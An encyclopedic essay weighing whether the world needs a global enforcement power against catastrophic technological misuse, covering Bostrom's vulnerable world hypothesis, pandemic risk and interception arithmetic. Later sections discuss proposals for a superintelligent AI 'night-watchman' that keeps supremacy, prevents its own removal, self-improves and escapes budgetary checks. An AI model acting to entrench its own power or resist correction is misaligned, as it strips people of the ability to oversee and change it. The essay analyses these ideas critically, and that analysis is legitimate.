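# A global enforcement power against catastrophic misuse of technology: whether it is needed, and whether it could be limited to emergencies

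## The question and its terms

A global enforcement body is an agency that could detect prohibited acts anywhere in the world and stop them before anyone carried them out. No such agency exists, but the idea draws attention because some technologies may become so cheap and powerful that a handful of people could do harm that once required an army. The two questions are whether the world needs such a body and whether it could be limited to emergencies.

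The clearest case is a pathogen. Suppose that one trained biologist makes a virus that spreads between people as easily as the early strains behind COVID-19 but kills a far larger share of those who catch it, and then releases it in several airports. Kevin Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, treats this as a realistic prospect, though nobody could have done it at the time because nobody had a credible example of a virus likely to start a new pandemic. Skill was less of an obstacle. Esvelt, a biotechnologist, guessed from American degree counts that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest published methods. If someone identified such a virus and published its genome, the destructive reach of those people (the largest harm that an individual or small group can do with what it can buy, learn or be given) would suddenly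 become much greater. Esvelt does not think the catastrophe is especially likely, but he considers even a tiny chance of it intolerable.

Punishment does very little here, because convicting the biologist does not stop a virus that is already spreading. The threat of punishment may prevent a release, but only by someone who fears it. Esvelt divides possible users of such a virus by motive. Retaliation deters governments, including rogue ones, and to some degree extremists who hope to use the virus as leverage. It does not deter the people he calls zealots, who want the deaths themselves. His historical example is Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist who joined the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, started its biological weapons programme in 1990 and stayed active until his arrest in 1995.

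Good policing of laboratories in most countries helps little if one country does it badly, because a pathogen released there can quickly reach the others. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus illustrates how fast this can happen. South Africa reported it on 24 November 2021 and the World Health Organization named it two days later, according to WHO's *New COVID-19 variant of concern named Omicron* (2021). By 18 December, WHO had reports of it from 89 countries, according to Cyprus Mail's *Omicron cases doubling in areas with local spread* (2021). *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia* traces infections among athletes who met in Brno on 12–14 November, and concludes that Omicron was already circulating in Europe several weeks before South Africa identified it.

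Border controls came too late to change this. Britain restricted arrivals from southern Africa, yet *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* attributes a substantial proportion of England's BA.1 infections to a small number of introductions before or during the early restrictions. Many more cases then arrived from epidemics in other countries, by routes the restrictions did not cover. *Cryptic spread of SARS-CoV-2 undermined targeted travel restrictions* compares the estimated arrival of new variants in each country with the date of the travel restrictions against them, and finds that the restrictions failed to prevent undetected local spread. This evidence concerns selective bans imposed after a variant had already travelled, so it does not show that an early and complete border closure would also fail. But a government can only close its borders early if it knows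 that something is coming, and it would have no warning if a biologist released a virus in secret. Esvelt expects a release in airports to spread considerably faster than an outbreak that begins at one remote site.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The general form of this worry comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). He asks whether the urn also holds a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

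Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. By his reckoning, a 15 per cent death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, as a share of world population, and the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most. He deliberately sets both thresholds well short of extinction, because he wants a level of harm at which a person who dislikes surveillance or world government might reasonably accept more of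 either to avoid it.

The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present order of things, and it has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States lack the real-time surveillance and interception that would make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states think their vital security is at stake.
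- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Those few are the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom uses "anarchic" to mean a lack of control over individuals within states as well as the lack of any authority above states, which is the usual meaning in international relations. Murder persists even in well-run countries that try hard to prevent it, and that has been tolerable because one murderer can do only limited harm.

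Bostrom thinks the residual plausibly includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He offers no survey or count, but his argument doesn't really need one, because it depends on how many members of the residual also have the means, and for some technologies one such person would be enough. This is also why he expects little from efforts to make people less murderous. Suppose nobody knows how many willing people it would take for a new technology to devastate civilization, and the number could equally well fall anywhere across four powers of ten. Halving the residual reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which averts devastation in about 7.5 per cent of the possible cases. Bostrom's own rough figure is 5 or 10 per cent.

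The hypothesis gives no date, and its prediction of doom is conditional. Its "unless" clause leaves open which of the three features has to change. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He declines to judge whether the remedies would be worth their dangers.

He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types. In Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after an imagined accident in a particle accelerator), a technology carries a hidden risk, and people devastate civilization by accident even though they mean well and cooperate. In Type-1 ("easy nukes"), a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. In Type-2b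 ("worse global warming"), many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up to devastation.

The dispute over a global enforcement body is mainly about Type-1, where individuals gain the means of mass destruction. In this type, the harder an attack is to carry out, the more harm it must do for the world to count as vulnerable. Bostrom illustrates this with two cases. In the first, five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. That world would be dreadful, but most cities would probably survive, and it might not count as vulnerable. In the second, the same five people could in a year produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. Only one group anywhere would have to succeed, and Bostrom would expect civilization to last a few years at most. The biologist with the airport virus is close to the second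 case. The other types need different remedies, and better policing of individuals may even worsen Type-2a, because, as Bostrom notes, the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

### What a global enforcement body would have to do

To stop a Type-1 catastrophe, somebody has to detect the preparations, decide that they are what they seem, and intervene in time.

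The difficulty of detection depends on the technology. Bostrom asks how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer could tell them apart from activities that nobody wants to forbid. In his imaginary history of easy nuclear weapons, a bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery, so detection is about as hard as it could be because the ingredients are in every house. Detection is easier for a virus made from purchased DNA, because the seller can check the order.

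The decision may have to be made quickly and on poor evidence. Bostrom describes an unfavourable case in which a blogger works out how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, and the authorities have hours or days to respond. Acting needlessly and failing to act can both do serious harm, and fear changes which mistake people are more willing to risk. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

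Intervention can mean a warning, a seizure of equipment, an arrest or an armed raid. The body is *global* because it can do these things, or force a government to do them, even in a country whose government refuses. Bostrom writes that, faced with a pathogen that could kill billions, a state that declined to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. His argument that prevention must therefore be global is strong given its premises, but these include a technology that does not yet exist.

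These tasks could be split among several organizations. National police forces could monitor and arrest people, while an international body dealt only with states that neglected the job. A treaty organization, a coalition of willing states, or a single dominant country could fill that international role. Bostrom concedes that a superpower strong enough to impose order on everyone else in a dire emergency would be sufficient for his hypothesis. Some recent proposals give the role to an AI system.

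Discussions of these forms often use another of Bostrom's terms, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world government in the ordinary sense, with a legislature, courts and officials whose authority covers the whole planet, would be a singleton if it had that much power, and so would a world dictatorship. The term also covers arrangements that are not governments in the ordinary sense. A moral code that everyone followed, and that rewarded those who kept it and penalized those who did not, could be a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine that did nothing except guarantee security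 and that hardly anyone noticed from day to day.

A global enforcement body would not be a singleton if the major powers could veto, defund or dissolve it, because it would not hold supreme power. But such a body might also fail to stop a major power, or anyone a major power chose to shelter. The more reliably a body can act against every state, the closer it comes to being a singleton. Bostrom observes that when one country is badly governed, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and better-run societies show its reformers what is possible. A badly governed singleton would lack these checks because it would have no neighbours.

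### Three meanings of "hands-off"

People who want a restrained enforcement body usually say that it would leave everyone alone unless something terrible was about to happen. That promise can be about the body's remit (which acts it may stop), its monitoring (how much it watches when nothing is wrong), or its trigger (who may set it in motion, and how rarely they do). A body can keep the promise in one of these senses and break it in the others.

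In the scheme Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit all day. Software interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The argument for the system supports only a very narrow remit, the suppression of acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the monitoring is total. The remit may also soon widen, since Bostrom counts it as a benefit that the same tags could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

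Bostrom also describes a standby version, in which governments build the whole system in advance but do little monitoring until a threat appears. They would rarely activate it fully, but anyone who gained the power to do so would control the whole system. He accepts this point and calls the result "turnkey totalitarianism".

The dominant superpower is hands-off in another way. It might watch nobody in particular and intervene only once in fifty years, but no list limits what it may intervene against, and it alone decides what counts as an emergency.

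Control over the sale of synthetic DNA reverses the pattern. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. An authority overseeing those companies would have a narrow remit and see only their orders, but it might use its power often, perhaps blocking a suspicious order every week without most people noticing.

An emergency-only power is a global enforcement body that may use force only against a short list of catastrophic acts and otherwise leaves states and people alone. This definition limits which acts the body may use force against, but it leaves open how much monitoring the body would need to know when to act, and who would decide to use force.

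There are four main positions. The first, which follows from Bostrom's reasoning, is that once individuals can cause mass destruction, only prevention that reaches into every country can make the world safe. Supporters of an emergency-only power accept the need for such reach but want it used only against a short list of catastrophes. Some of them propose an AI "night-watchman", named after Robert Nozick's minimal state. A third group, including Esvelt, would rather build defences that make attacks less damaging and to control chokepoints, meaning the materials, machines or services that a dangerous project needs and few suppliers provide. Opponents of any global power think it would be a worse danger than the misuse it is meant to prevent, because nobody outside it could correct it and its rulers or rules might become permanent.

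## The case that prevention has to be global

Bostrom begins his case for global prevention with the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it on a walk in September 1933, annoyed after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". A nuclear bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only an electric current and a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

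In this "easy nukes" history, Szilard tries to keep his discovery secret. He cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces Einstein, the two of them convince President Roosevelt, and the United States shuts its university physics departments. The students and professors who have lost their field wonder what the secret is, and some of them work it out. Physicists abroad discover it independently. The government can then try to eliminate the ingredients, but the economy needs metal, and old glass will remain long after the last factory closes. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities, and the survivors live with paid informers, police raids on their homes and harsh punishment for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic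 scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

The story is fiction and cannot show that such a discovery is waiting, but ruling one out is harder than it looks. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy is not what makes bombs expensive. He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think one impossible until they learned enough chemistry to start one, which would then burn everything. Nielsen calls a simple, cheap and immensely destructive method a "recipe for ruin". In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024), he expects people to find one eventually, though he presents this as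 an opinion and does not argue for it in detail. He adds that physics alone does not determine whether a method is ruinous, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune.

Bostrom does not number his steps, but his argument has roughly this structure:

1. If technology keeps advancing, someone may discover an easy way for one person or a small group to cause mass destruction.
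2. In any large population a few people would use it, whatever the penalty.
3. Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence, better motives and greater caution would each fail against some discoveries of this kind.
4. Against those discoveries, the remaining protection is to catch almost everyone who starts preparing an attack.
5. Some states will be unwilling or unable to do this, and each of them exposes all the others.
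6. The capacity to do it takes years to build, while the discovery may give only hours or days of warning.

He concludes that there is a reason to build, in advance, a system of preventive policing that reaches into every country.

### The remedies Bostrom finds insufficient

The most drastic remedy would be to stop inventing things. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but this is not a lasting solution where protection remains much harder than destruction.

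Secrecy fails in the easy nukes story because so many people can break it independently. If a hundred people know a secret and each has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. Even if they all keep the secret, somebody else can make the same discovery. Bostrom also gives discouraging historical examples. American agencies tried to block the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s and failed, and when scientists argued in public about whether to publish certain bird flu experiments, the argument drew attention to the results.

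Restricting materials has worked much better, at least for nuclear weapons, because few places can produce fissile material. It does not work if the ingredients are already in every house when someone discovers how to use them dangerously, or if too much of the economy depends on them. Deterrence fails against people like Esvelt's zealots, even if they are certain to be caught.

Changing people's motives would achieve little, as Bostrom's estimate suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual" would reduce the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10 per cent. He treats it as roughly equally likely that a new destructive technology would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Suppose that the residual, the people willing and able to use the technology this way, numbers 8,000, and that devastation means 1.2 billion deaths, his threshold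 of 15 per cent of the world's population. That would take 1,200 attackers if each killed a million people, and twelve if each killed a hundred million. Halving the residual to 4,000 therefore leaves more than enough attackers in every case on his list. It would help only if devastation required between 4,000 and 8,000 of them.

Bostrom makes an exception for the first few years of a technology that only experts with special equipment can use, when closer screening of staff in the relevant laboratories could do some good and gain time. The United States already requires institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to vet their staff. But he points out that someone who fails such a check can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the checks focus on microbe samples, while the worry is increasingly about information.

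More caution among scientists does almost nothing to prevent a deliberate attack, because the attacker is not trying to be careful. Risk assessment helps only if it leads to some other measure, and it may itself reveal dangerous information.

None of these remedies is a *general* solution, which Bostrom requires because nobody knows which discovery will come next. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive technology for a similar reason, since defences would have to be good enough in every relevant domain. But surveillance does not quite meet the standard either, because it would miss an attack whose preparations were too quick or looked too much like innocent work. Bostrom also mostly considers the other remedies one at a time. Several partial measures together might keep a technology in far fewer hands, which could matter a great deal even if none would be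 enough alone.

### From national policing to global enforcement

A state could in principle do all the necessary policing inside its own borders, but its citizens would still be exposed to attacks from outside. Bostrom calls a state delinquent if it puts its citizens' privacy ahead of this policing. Such a state may be well run in every other way, but it would expose the rest of the world to as much danger as a failed state would, and people planning an attack would have a reason to move there.

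This is why he thinks some dangers require both stronger policing within states and stronger governance above them. Police can watch people who are hard to regulate, but if a government has reasons not to use its police for this, someone has to persuade or overrule it.

This step is most convincing for things that spread by themselves. Border guards might find a bomb in a vehicle or container, but a virus travels in people who do not know they carry it. The argument also leaves open what other states may do if one refuses to do its part. Bostrom says that they would have "ground for complaint", and that an effective global institution could compel the state to act. Inspections, money, technical help and trade sanctions lie between complaint and compulsion, and a government that lacks laboratories or trained police may need help more than threats. His reasoning makes a country's safeguards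 a legitimate concern of every other country, but showing that force is the right response when they are missing would take more argument.

### Why the capacity would have to come first

Bostrom doubts that governments would act in time if they waited until a real threat appeared, and his main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them. Getting rid of most of the weapons would have greatly reduced that danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but after decades of effort they managed only limited disarmament.

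International agreements are slow because diplomats have to explain why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up an organization to carry them out. One reluctant country can hold up the rest for years, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as a more successful case.

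A Type-1 discovery might leave no time to build a worldwide surveillance system. In Bostrom's example of the blogger, governments have hours or days to respond, whereas building the system would take many years even with full political support. Bostrom says the danger could even become clear only after it is too late to act. Some people may deny it until then, and governments may be unable to explain it publicly without telling attackers what to do. He concludes that the system would have to exist beforehand, though perhaps mostly switched off.

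The strength of the case for building the system early depends on how quickly a technology becomes easy to use. Bostrom allows that some dangerous inventions would begin as difficult procedures for specialists and spread to ordinary people only after several years. Governments would then have some warning, and a small disaster or two might persuade the public that the system was needed. The case is strongest for a sudden discovery that anyone can use at once, but governments would have to prepare for it without knowing which technology the system would need to control.

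### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a system that might be good enough, the High-tech Panopticon, in which people wear "freedom tags." Software classifies each wearer's activities from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues, and "freedom officers" in large monitoring stations review suspicious recordings. A wearer who keeps going after repeated warnings may be arrested. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not protect a plotter, because the tag could record what its wearer typed and what appeared on the screen.

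The system has some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, and software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have. He also mentions a milder version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags.

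Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost per person fell to around US$140 a year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is hypothetical, since he does not add up what the tags, data centres and officers would cost. He expects the price of cameras, storage and computing to keep falling, and thinks that at $140 the system would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. He does not estimate what share of plots it would catch.

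### How reliable interception would have to be

A rough calculation shows how high that share might need to be. It is purely illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates in it:

*attacks per year = people with access × share willing × yearly chance of a successful attempt × share not intercepted*

Suppose everyone in a world of eight billion has access to the technology, and one person in a million is willing to use it for an attack. If each of those 8,000 people has a 10 per cent chance per year of carrying out an attack when nobody intervenes, there would be 800 attacks a year. To hold them to one a century, the police could miss only one in 80,000, which means intercepting about 99.999 per cent. A system that caught 99.9 per cent would still let through an attack roughly every fifteen months.

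Esvelt says in the Asterisk interview *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* that about 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch. If only that many specialists had access, the same rates would give 0.003 attacks a year, or one in about 330 years, even if none were intercepted.

| People with access | Attacks per year without interception | Interception needed for one attack a century |
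|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.003 | none |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 90 per cent |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.9 per cent |
| 8 billion | 800 | about 99.999 per cent |

The case for near-perfect surveillance therefore depends mainly on how many people have access. The share of people who are willing could easily be ten times higher or lower than one in a million, but the number with access differs by a factor of more than 250,000 between the top and bottom rows.

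On the same figures, if everyone had access and states with 99 per cent of the world's population stopped every attack, the 80 million people in the remaining states would still produce eight attacks a year. To hold the total to one a century, the world could leave only about 100,000 people unwatched, fewer than live in many cities. If only 30,000 specialists had access, one uncooperative country would hardly change the total.

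The formula treats the number of willing people as fixed, although an arrested plotter will not usually try again. If people typically stayed willing for forty years, it would take about 200 new ones a year to keep the number at 8,000, and in the long run there could be at most 200 attempts a year. The police would still have to stop 99.995 per cent of attempts.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that specialists are no more likely than anyone else to be willing to attack. At one in a million, 30,000 specialists would include on average 0.03 willing attackers. One person who trained as a virologist in order to start a pandemic would raise the expected rate from one attack every 330 years to about one every ten years. The 330-year estimate is not reassuring, because Aum Shinrikyo already had a graduate-trained virologist.

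The number of specialists is also uncertain. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) searched a medical database for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000 author names that appeared on at least five of them. He uses this as an estimate of how many people might be able to exploit a future weapon based on such a technique. In his model, one use ends civilization, and a civilization's average survival time is less than one divided by the product of the number of people with access and each person's yearly chance of using the weapon. With 180,000 people and the yearly chance of one in ten million from the example above, the average is under 56 years, with an even chance of disaster within 39. If the number of people with access grew by 2 per cent a year, the 39 years would fall to about 29. Publishing papers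 on genetic techniques is much easier than making and releasing such a weapon, so his count may be far too high for any particular weapon.

Esvelt forecast in 2022 that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to cause new pandemics single-handedly. That would put the world near the top of the table, where screening and other partial measures can still do much to prevent misuse. The bottom rows require a technology that people with no special training can use. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, expects artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) to move the world toward those rows by lowering the barriers to creating dangerous technologies.

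### Huemer's version of the argument

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado with libertarian sympathies, reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he observes that technologies become more powerful, that they produce a given effect for less money, time and skill, and that both good and bad people can use them. He argues that if these trends continue long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily, and that among eight billion people, somebody will want to.

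Huemer does not think that better upbringing would solve this. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet some still kill themselves or choose celibacy. Culture can make murder rare, but not rare enough if any one person could kill everyone else. He also doubts targeted restrictions and defences, mainly because nobody can anticipate every threat. That leaves close monitoring of everyone at all times, especially government officials. His list ends with a blank fourth option, "a better alternative", which he asks his readers to fill in. When a reader replied that states are also a danger to humanity, Huemer agreed, but said that this did not explain what to do about dangerous individuals.

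The extrapolation is the weakest part of this version. Technology can keep getting more powerful without ever letting one person kill everybody, and Nielsen's point about immunity suggests that whether one person could do so depends partly on what else people have built by then. Extinction is also much harder to cause than devastation. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that kills about half the population. At those rates there would be around a thousand releases in the first year, yet on average it took 8,000 years for the population to fall below 4,000. Nearly everyone would have died long before then, so the result isn't reassuring, but it shows that a population can be devastated quickly and still take a long time to go extinct. Huemer also says little about borders, so the argument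 for moving from a watchful state to a global one has to come from Bostrom.

Bostrom claims only to offer a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, one whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Other considerations could outweigh it, and he names several without trying to weigh them, including the help that surveillance would give to despots and the danger that a captured world government would end political progress. Critics sometimes miss how limited his claim is. In the discussion of *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay against Bostrom's proposal, one reader objected that he had never offered surveillance as a cure for everything. The essayist admitted to sloppy language but still thought the narrower claim wrong. Bostrom suggests beginning with smaller measures, such as tracking key biological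 materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, but warns that these would cover only some of the possible threats.

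## The case for a power that acts only in emergencies

Someone who accepts that prevention has to reach into every country can still want the body responsible for it to do nothing else. The usual model is the minimal state that the American philosopher Robert Nozick defended in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a state is justified only if it does no more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts. This "night-watchman" state runs no schools and pays no pensions, but it claims a monopoly of force in its territory and would break up a private militia strong enough to defy it.

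Nozick also tried to show that such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. In his account, people hire agencies to protect them, and one agency comes to dominate an area. It then forbids people who haven't joined to enforce their own rights by methods it considers too risky. It owes them compensation, which it can provide by protecting them too.

A minimal state works differently when its members are countries. A country that gives up war loses its last means of pressing a claim, so it may want more in return than protection from invasion. A national minimal state can often wait for a victim to report a theft before acting, but a body meant to stop a pandemic has to act before there are any victims. People who dislike a global minimal state also can't escape it by moving to another country, as they could with a national one.

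Bostrom limits what his argument requires of a global power. Within countries, the argument covers only acts that nearly everyone condemns. Between countries, it supports the capacity to solve problems that would otherwise end in devastation, such as wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction, races to develop dangerous technologies and the very worst failures to protect shared resources. It gives no reason to make states cooperate on many other matters. But regulating a race to develop a technology could mean supervising laboratories in every advanced economy for decades, which goes beyond emergency work. Bostrom adds that his argument does not require the global power to use only fully legitimate means, so limits on its conduct need a separate argument.

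### A superintelligent night-watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online essay from 2025, proposes giving the task to an artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its author works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. He developed the idea during a week's visit to Forethought, a research organization that has not endorsed it. He later learned that Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, and the AI researcher David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022, under almost the same name.

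The essay describes a scenario in which the United States, China and perhaps others are racing to build ASI, the last stretch takes only a year or two, and researchers have mostly solved alignment. The author expects even this world to be dangerous. If many people had access to powerful AI, small groups could use it for bioterrorism. If one country had by far the best systems, its rivals might start a nuclear war rather than let it gain an unbeatable lead.

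He proposes that a leading state or a coalition build an ASI for the narrow purpose of keeping the peace, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. It would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and it would stop anyone from taking away its ability to do so. National governments would still handle ordinary murders.

For example, if the watchman saw Russia preparing to attack Poland, it would tell the Russian government that the attack would fail because the watchman is far stronger. A rational government would then call off the attack. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

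The essay has no such sequence for a bioterror attack. The author says that noticing one would be a little trickier than noticing an invasion, but guesses that it would not be very hard. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because secret attacks by small groups are the main reason for wanting a global enforcement body. Armies are large and slow to assemble, and the government that commands them usually hopes to gain something, so a credible warning gives it a reason to stop. A biologist who simply wants people to die has no such reason, and once the virus is released there is no weapon left to destroy. The watchman would have to find the virus before then, so it would need a way to see into laboratories.

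The author considers other superintelligent systems the biggest threat to the watchman. It would either block the training runs that might produce one or inspect each new system, perhaps throughout its training, to make sure it was safe. The watchman would keep improving itself so that it could allow stronger systems instead of holding back AI forever. It might pay for this by taking part in the world economy. It would then no longer depend on national budgets, which are one of the usual ways governments restrain an international body.

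No treaty could settle every case in advance. The founding powers would write compromises on the disputes they could foresee, and the author suggests, with regret, that China might join only if the rules made an exception for Taiwan. A panel of people, AI systems or people with AI advisers could then interpret the rules, much as courts interpret statutes. Or the watchman could resolve doubts itself, perhaps by simulating a chosen panel and doing what its members would agree on, or by working out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their strength. That weighting seems a poor way to judge an invasion, since the invader is usually the stronger side. The author would also let the major powers change the watchman's duties or retire it, if they all agreed.

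### Variants with less power or more overseers

The essay offers several alternatives in case countries do not trust one another enough to share a single system. Separate AI systems could handle biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy. Each would have a small remit, although the system handling unsafe AI would still have to be stronger than the AI it policed. Another version divides the work as the American constitution does, so that one system decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within the remit, and a third carries it out.

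The United States and China could also each build a watchman. The Chinese one might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one everybody else. If China then prepared to invade Taiwan, the American watchman might want to intervene and the Chinese one might want to prevent that. The author leaves open how they would settle this.

A weaker version of this power would have no weapons and would rely on diplomacy. It could help prevent a war between governments but would do little to stop a zealot from releasing a virus.

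The most conventional alternative is a treaty under which countries develop AI gradually and check one another's training methods. The author thinks this suits a world where AI improves more slowly and people do not fully trust it to be aligned. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a stricter treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using today's safe applications. Such a treaty has a single purpose and needs no superintelligent enforcer, but it covers only AI, so it would not stop someone from making a pathogen without advanced AI.

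### A watchman on every space probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) applies the idea to a future in which people settle other star systems. Punishment works badly over such distances. If settlers conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and most would rather strengthen their own defences than go and fight.

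Forethought worries that a single star system could harm all the others. Its inhabitants might waste vast resources in a race to claim territory, or create suffering on a scale far beyond factory farming. They might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. The reasoning resembles Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual, with star systems in place of people. Each system is very unlikely to do something terrible, but there would be so many of them, with cultures slowly growing apart, that some eventually would. Vacuum decay is an exception because it may be physically impossible to trigger, however many people try. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever do so deliberately.

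Every probe leaving the solar system would therefore carry a superintelligent AI to police the new colony. The AI would monitor industry and new AI systems there to make sure that it remained the strongest power. It would not let any probe leave the colony without a copy of itself. It would also stop forbidden activities, which would probably require it to inspect how the colonists used computers and other resources. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

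These watchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought hopes that the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, will be far below one. It describes billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, or at least 10^15 systems. The chance that any given watchman ever fails would then have to be far below one in 10^15.

If all the watchmen had the same design, one bug could affect every colony. Using different designs reduces that danger, but each extra design could have a serious flaw of its own, and one rogue star system might be enough to destroy the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of being flawed. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every watchman is flawed. Using ten designs nearly eliminates that chance, but raises the chance that at least one is flawed to nearly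 10 per cent.

Forethought admits that sending out the watchmen would be a form of lock-in, but considers it close to the minimum needed to avoid catastrophe. The alternatives it mentions include filling space with a single kind of blissful experience, which would end diversity, and letting one very wise AI make all the important decisions, which would end freedom. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested that before anyone leaves the solar system, people could increase everyone's resources tenfold at a time and see what goes wrong at each step.

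Forethought would not trust any present government with such powers, because surveillance built to catch terrorists can also find political dissidents. It expects engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precise limits on what they can do. Without strong guarantees that the global power would enforce only its narrow set of rules, Forethought would probably oppose the plan.

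### Human institutions with a single task

A power with a narrow role does not have to be a machine. Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a world of many small societies, where people choose the one that suits them. Alexander, an American essayist, reached this idea from liberal principles. He notes that Nozick had proposed the same utopia as the culmination of libertarian principles, and the blogger Mencius Moldbug as the culmination of conservative ones. Meaningness' *Archipelago politics* explains that the idea is attractive because people disagree radically about how to organize society, and many of them may be right about what suits people like themselves.

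A global institution called UniGov sits above these societies. According to the summary in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, it may override a society's sovereignty, but only to make sure that everyone can leave. Without a right to leave, a society could enslave its members or persecute a minority.

Even a right of exit would take a good deal of enforcement. UniGov would need access to people inside a closed community to find out whether anyone was being held there. It would have to decide at what age children may choose to leave, and make sure that some other society would accept those who left. A right of exit also protects people only from their own community, so it would not protect outsiders if that community were making a virus. In a vulnerable world, UniGov would also need a rule against mass destruction, which would be much harder to enforce.

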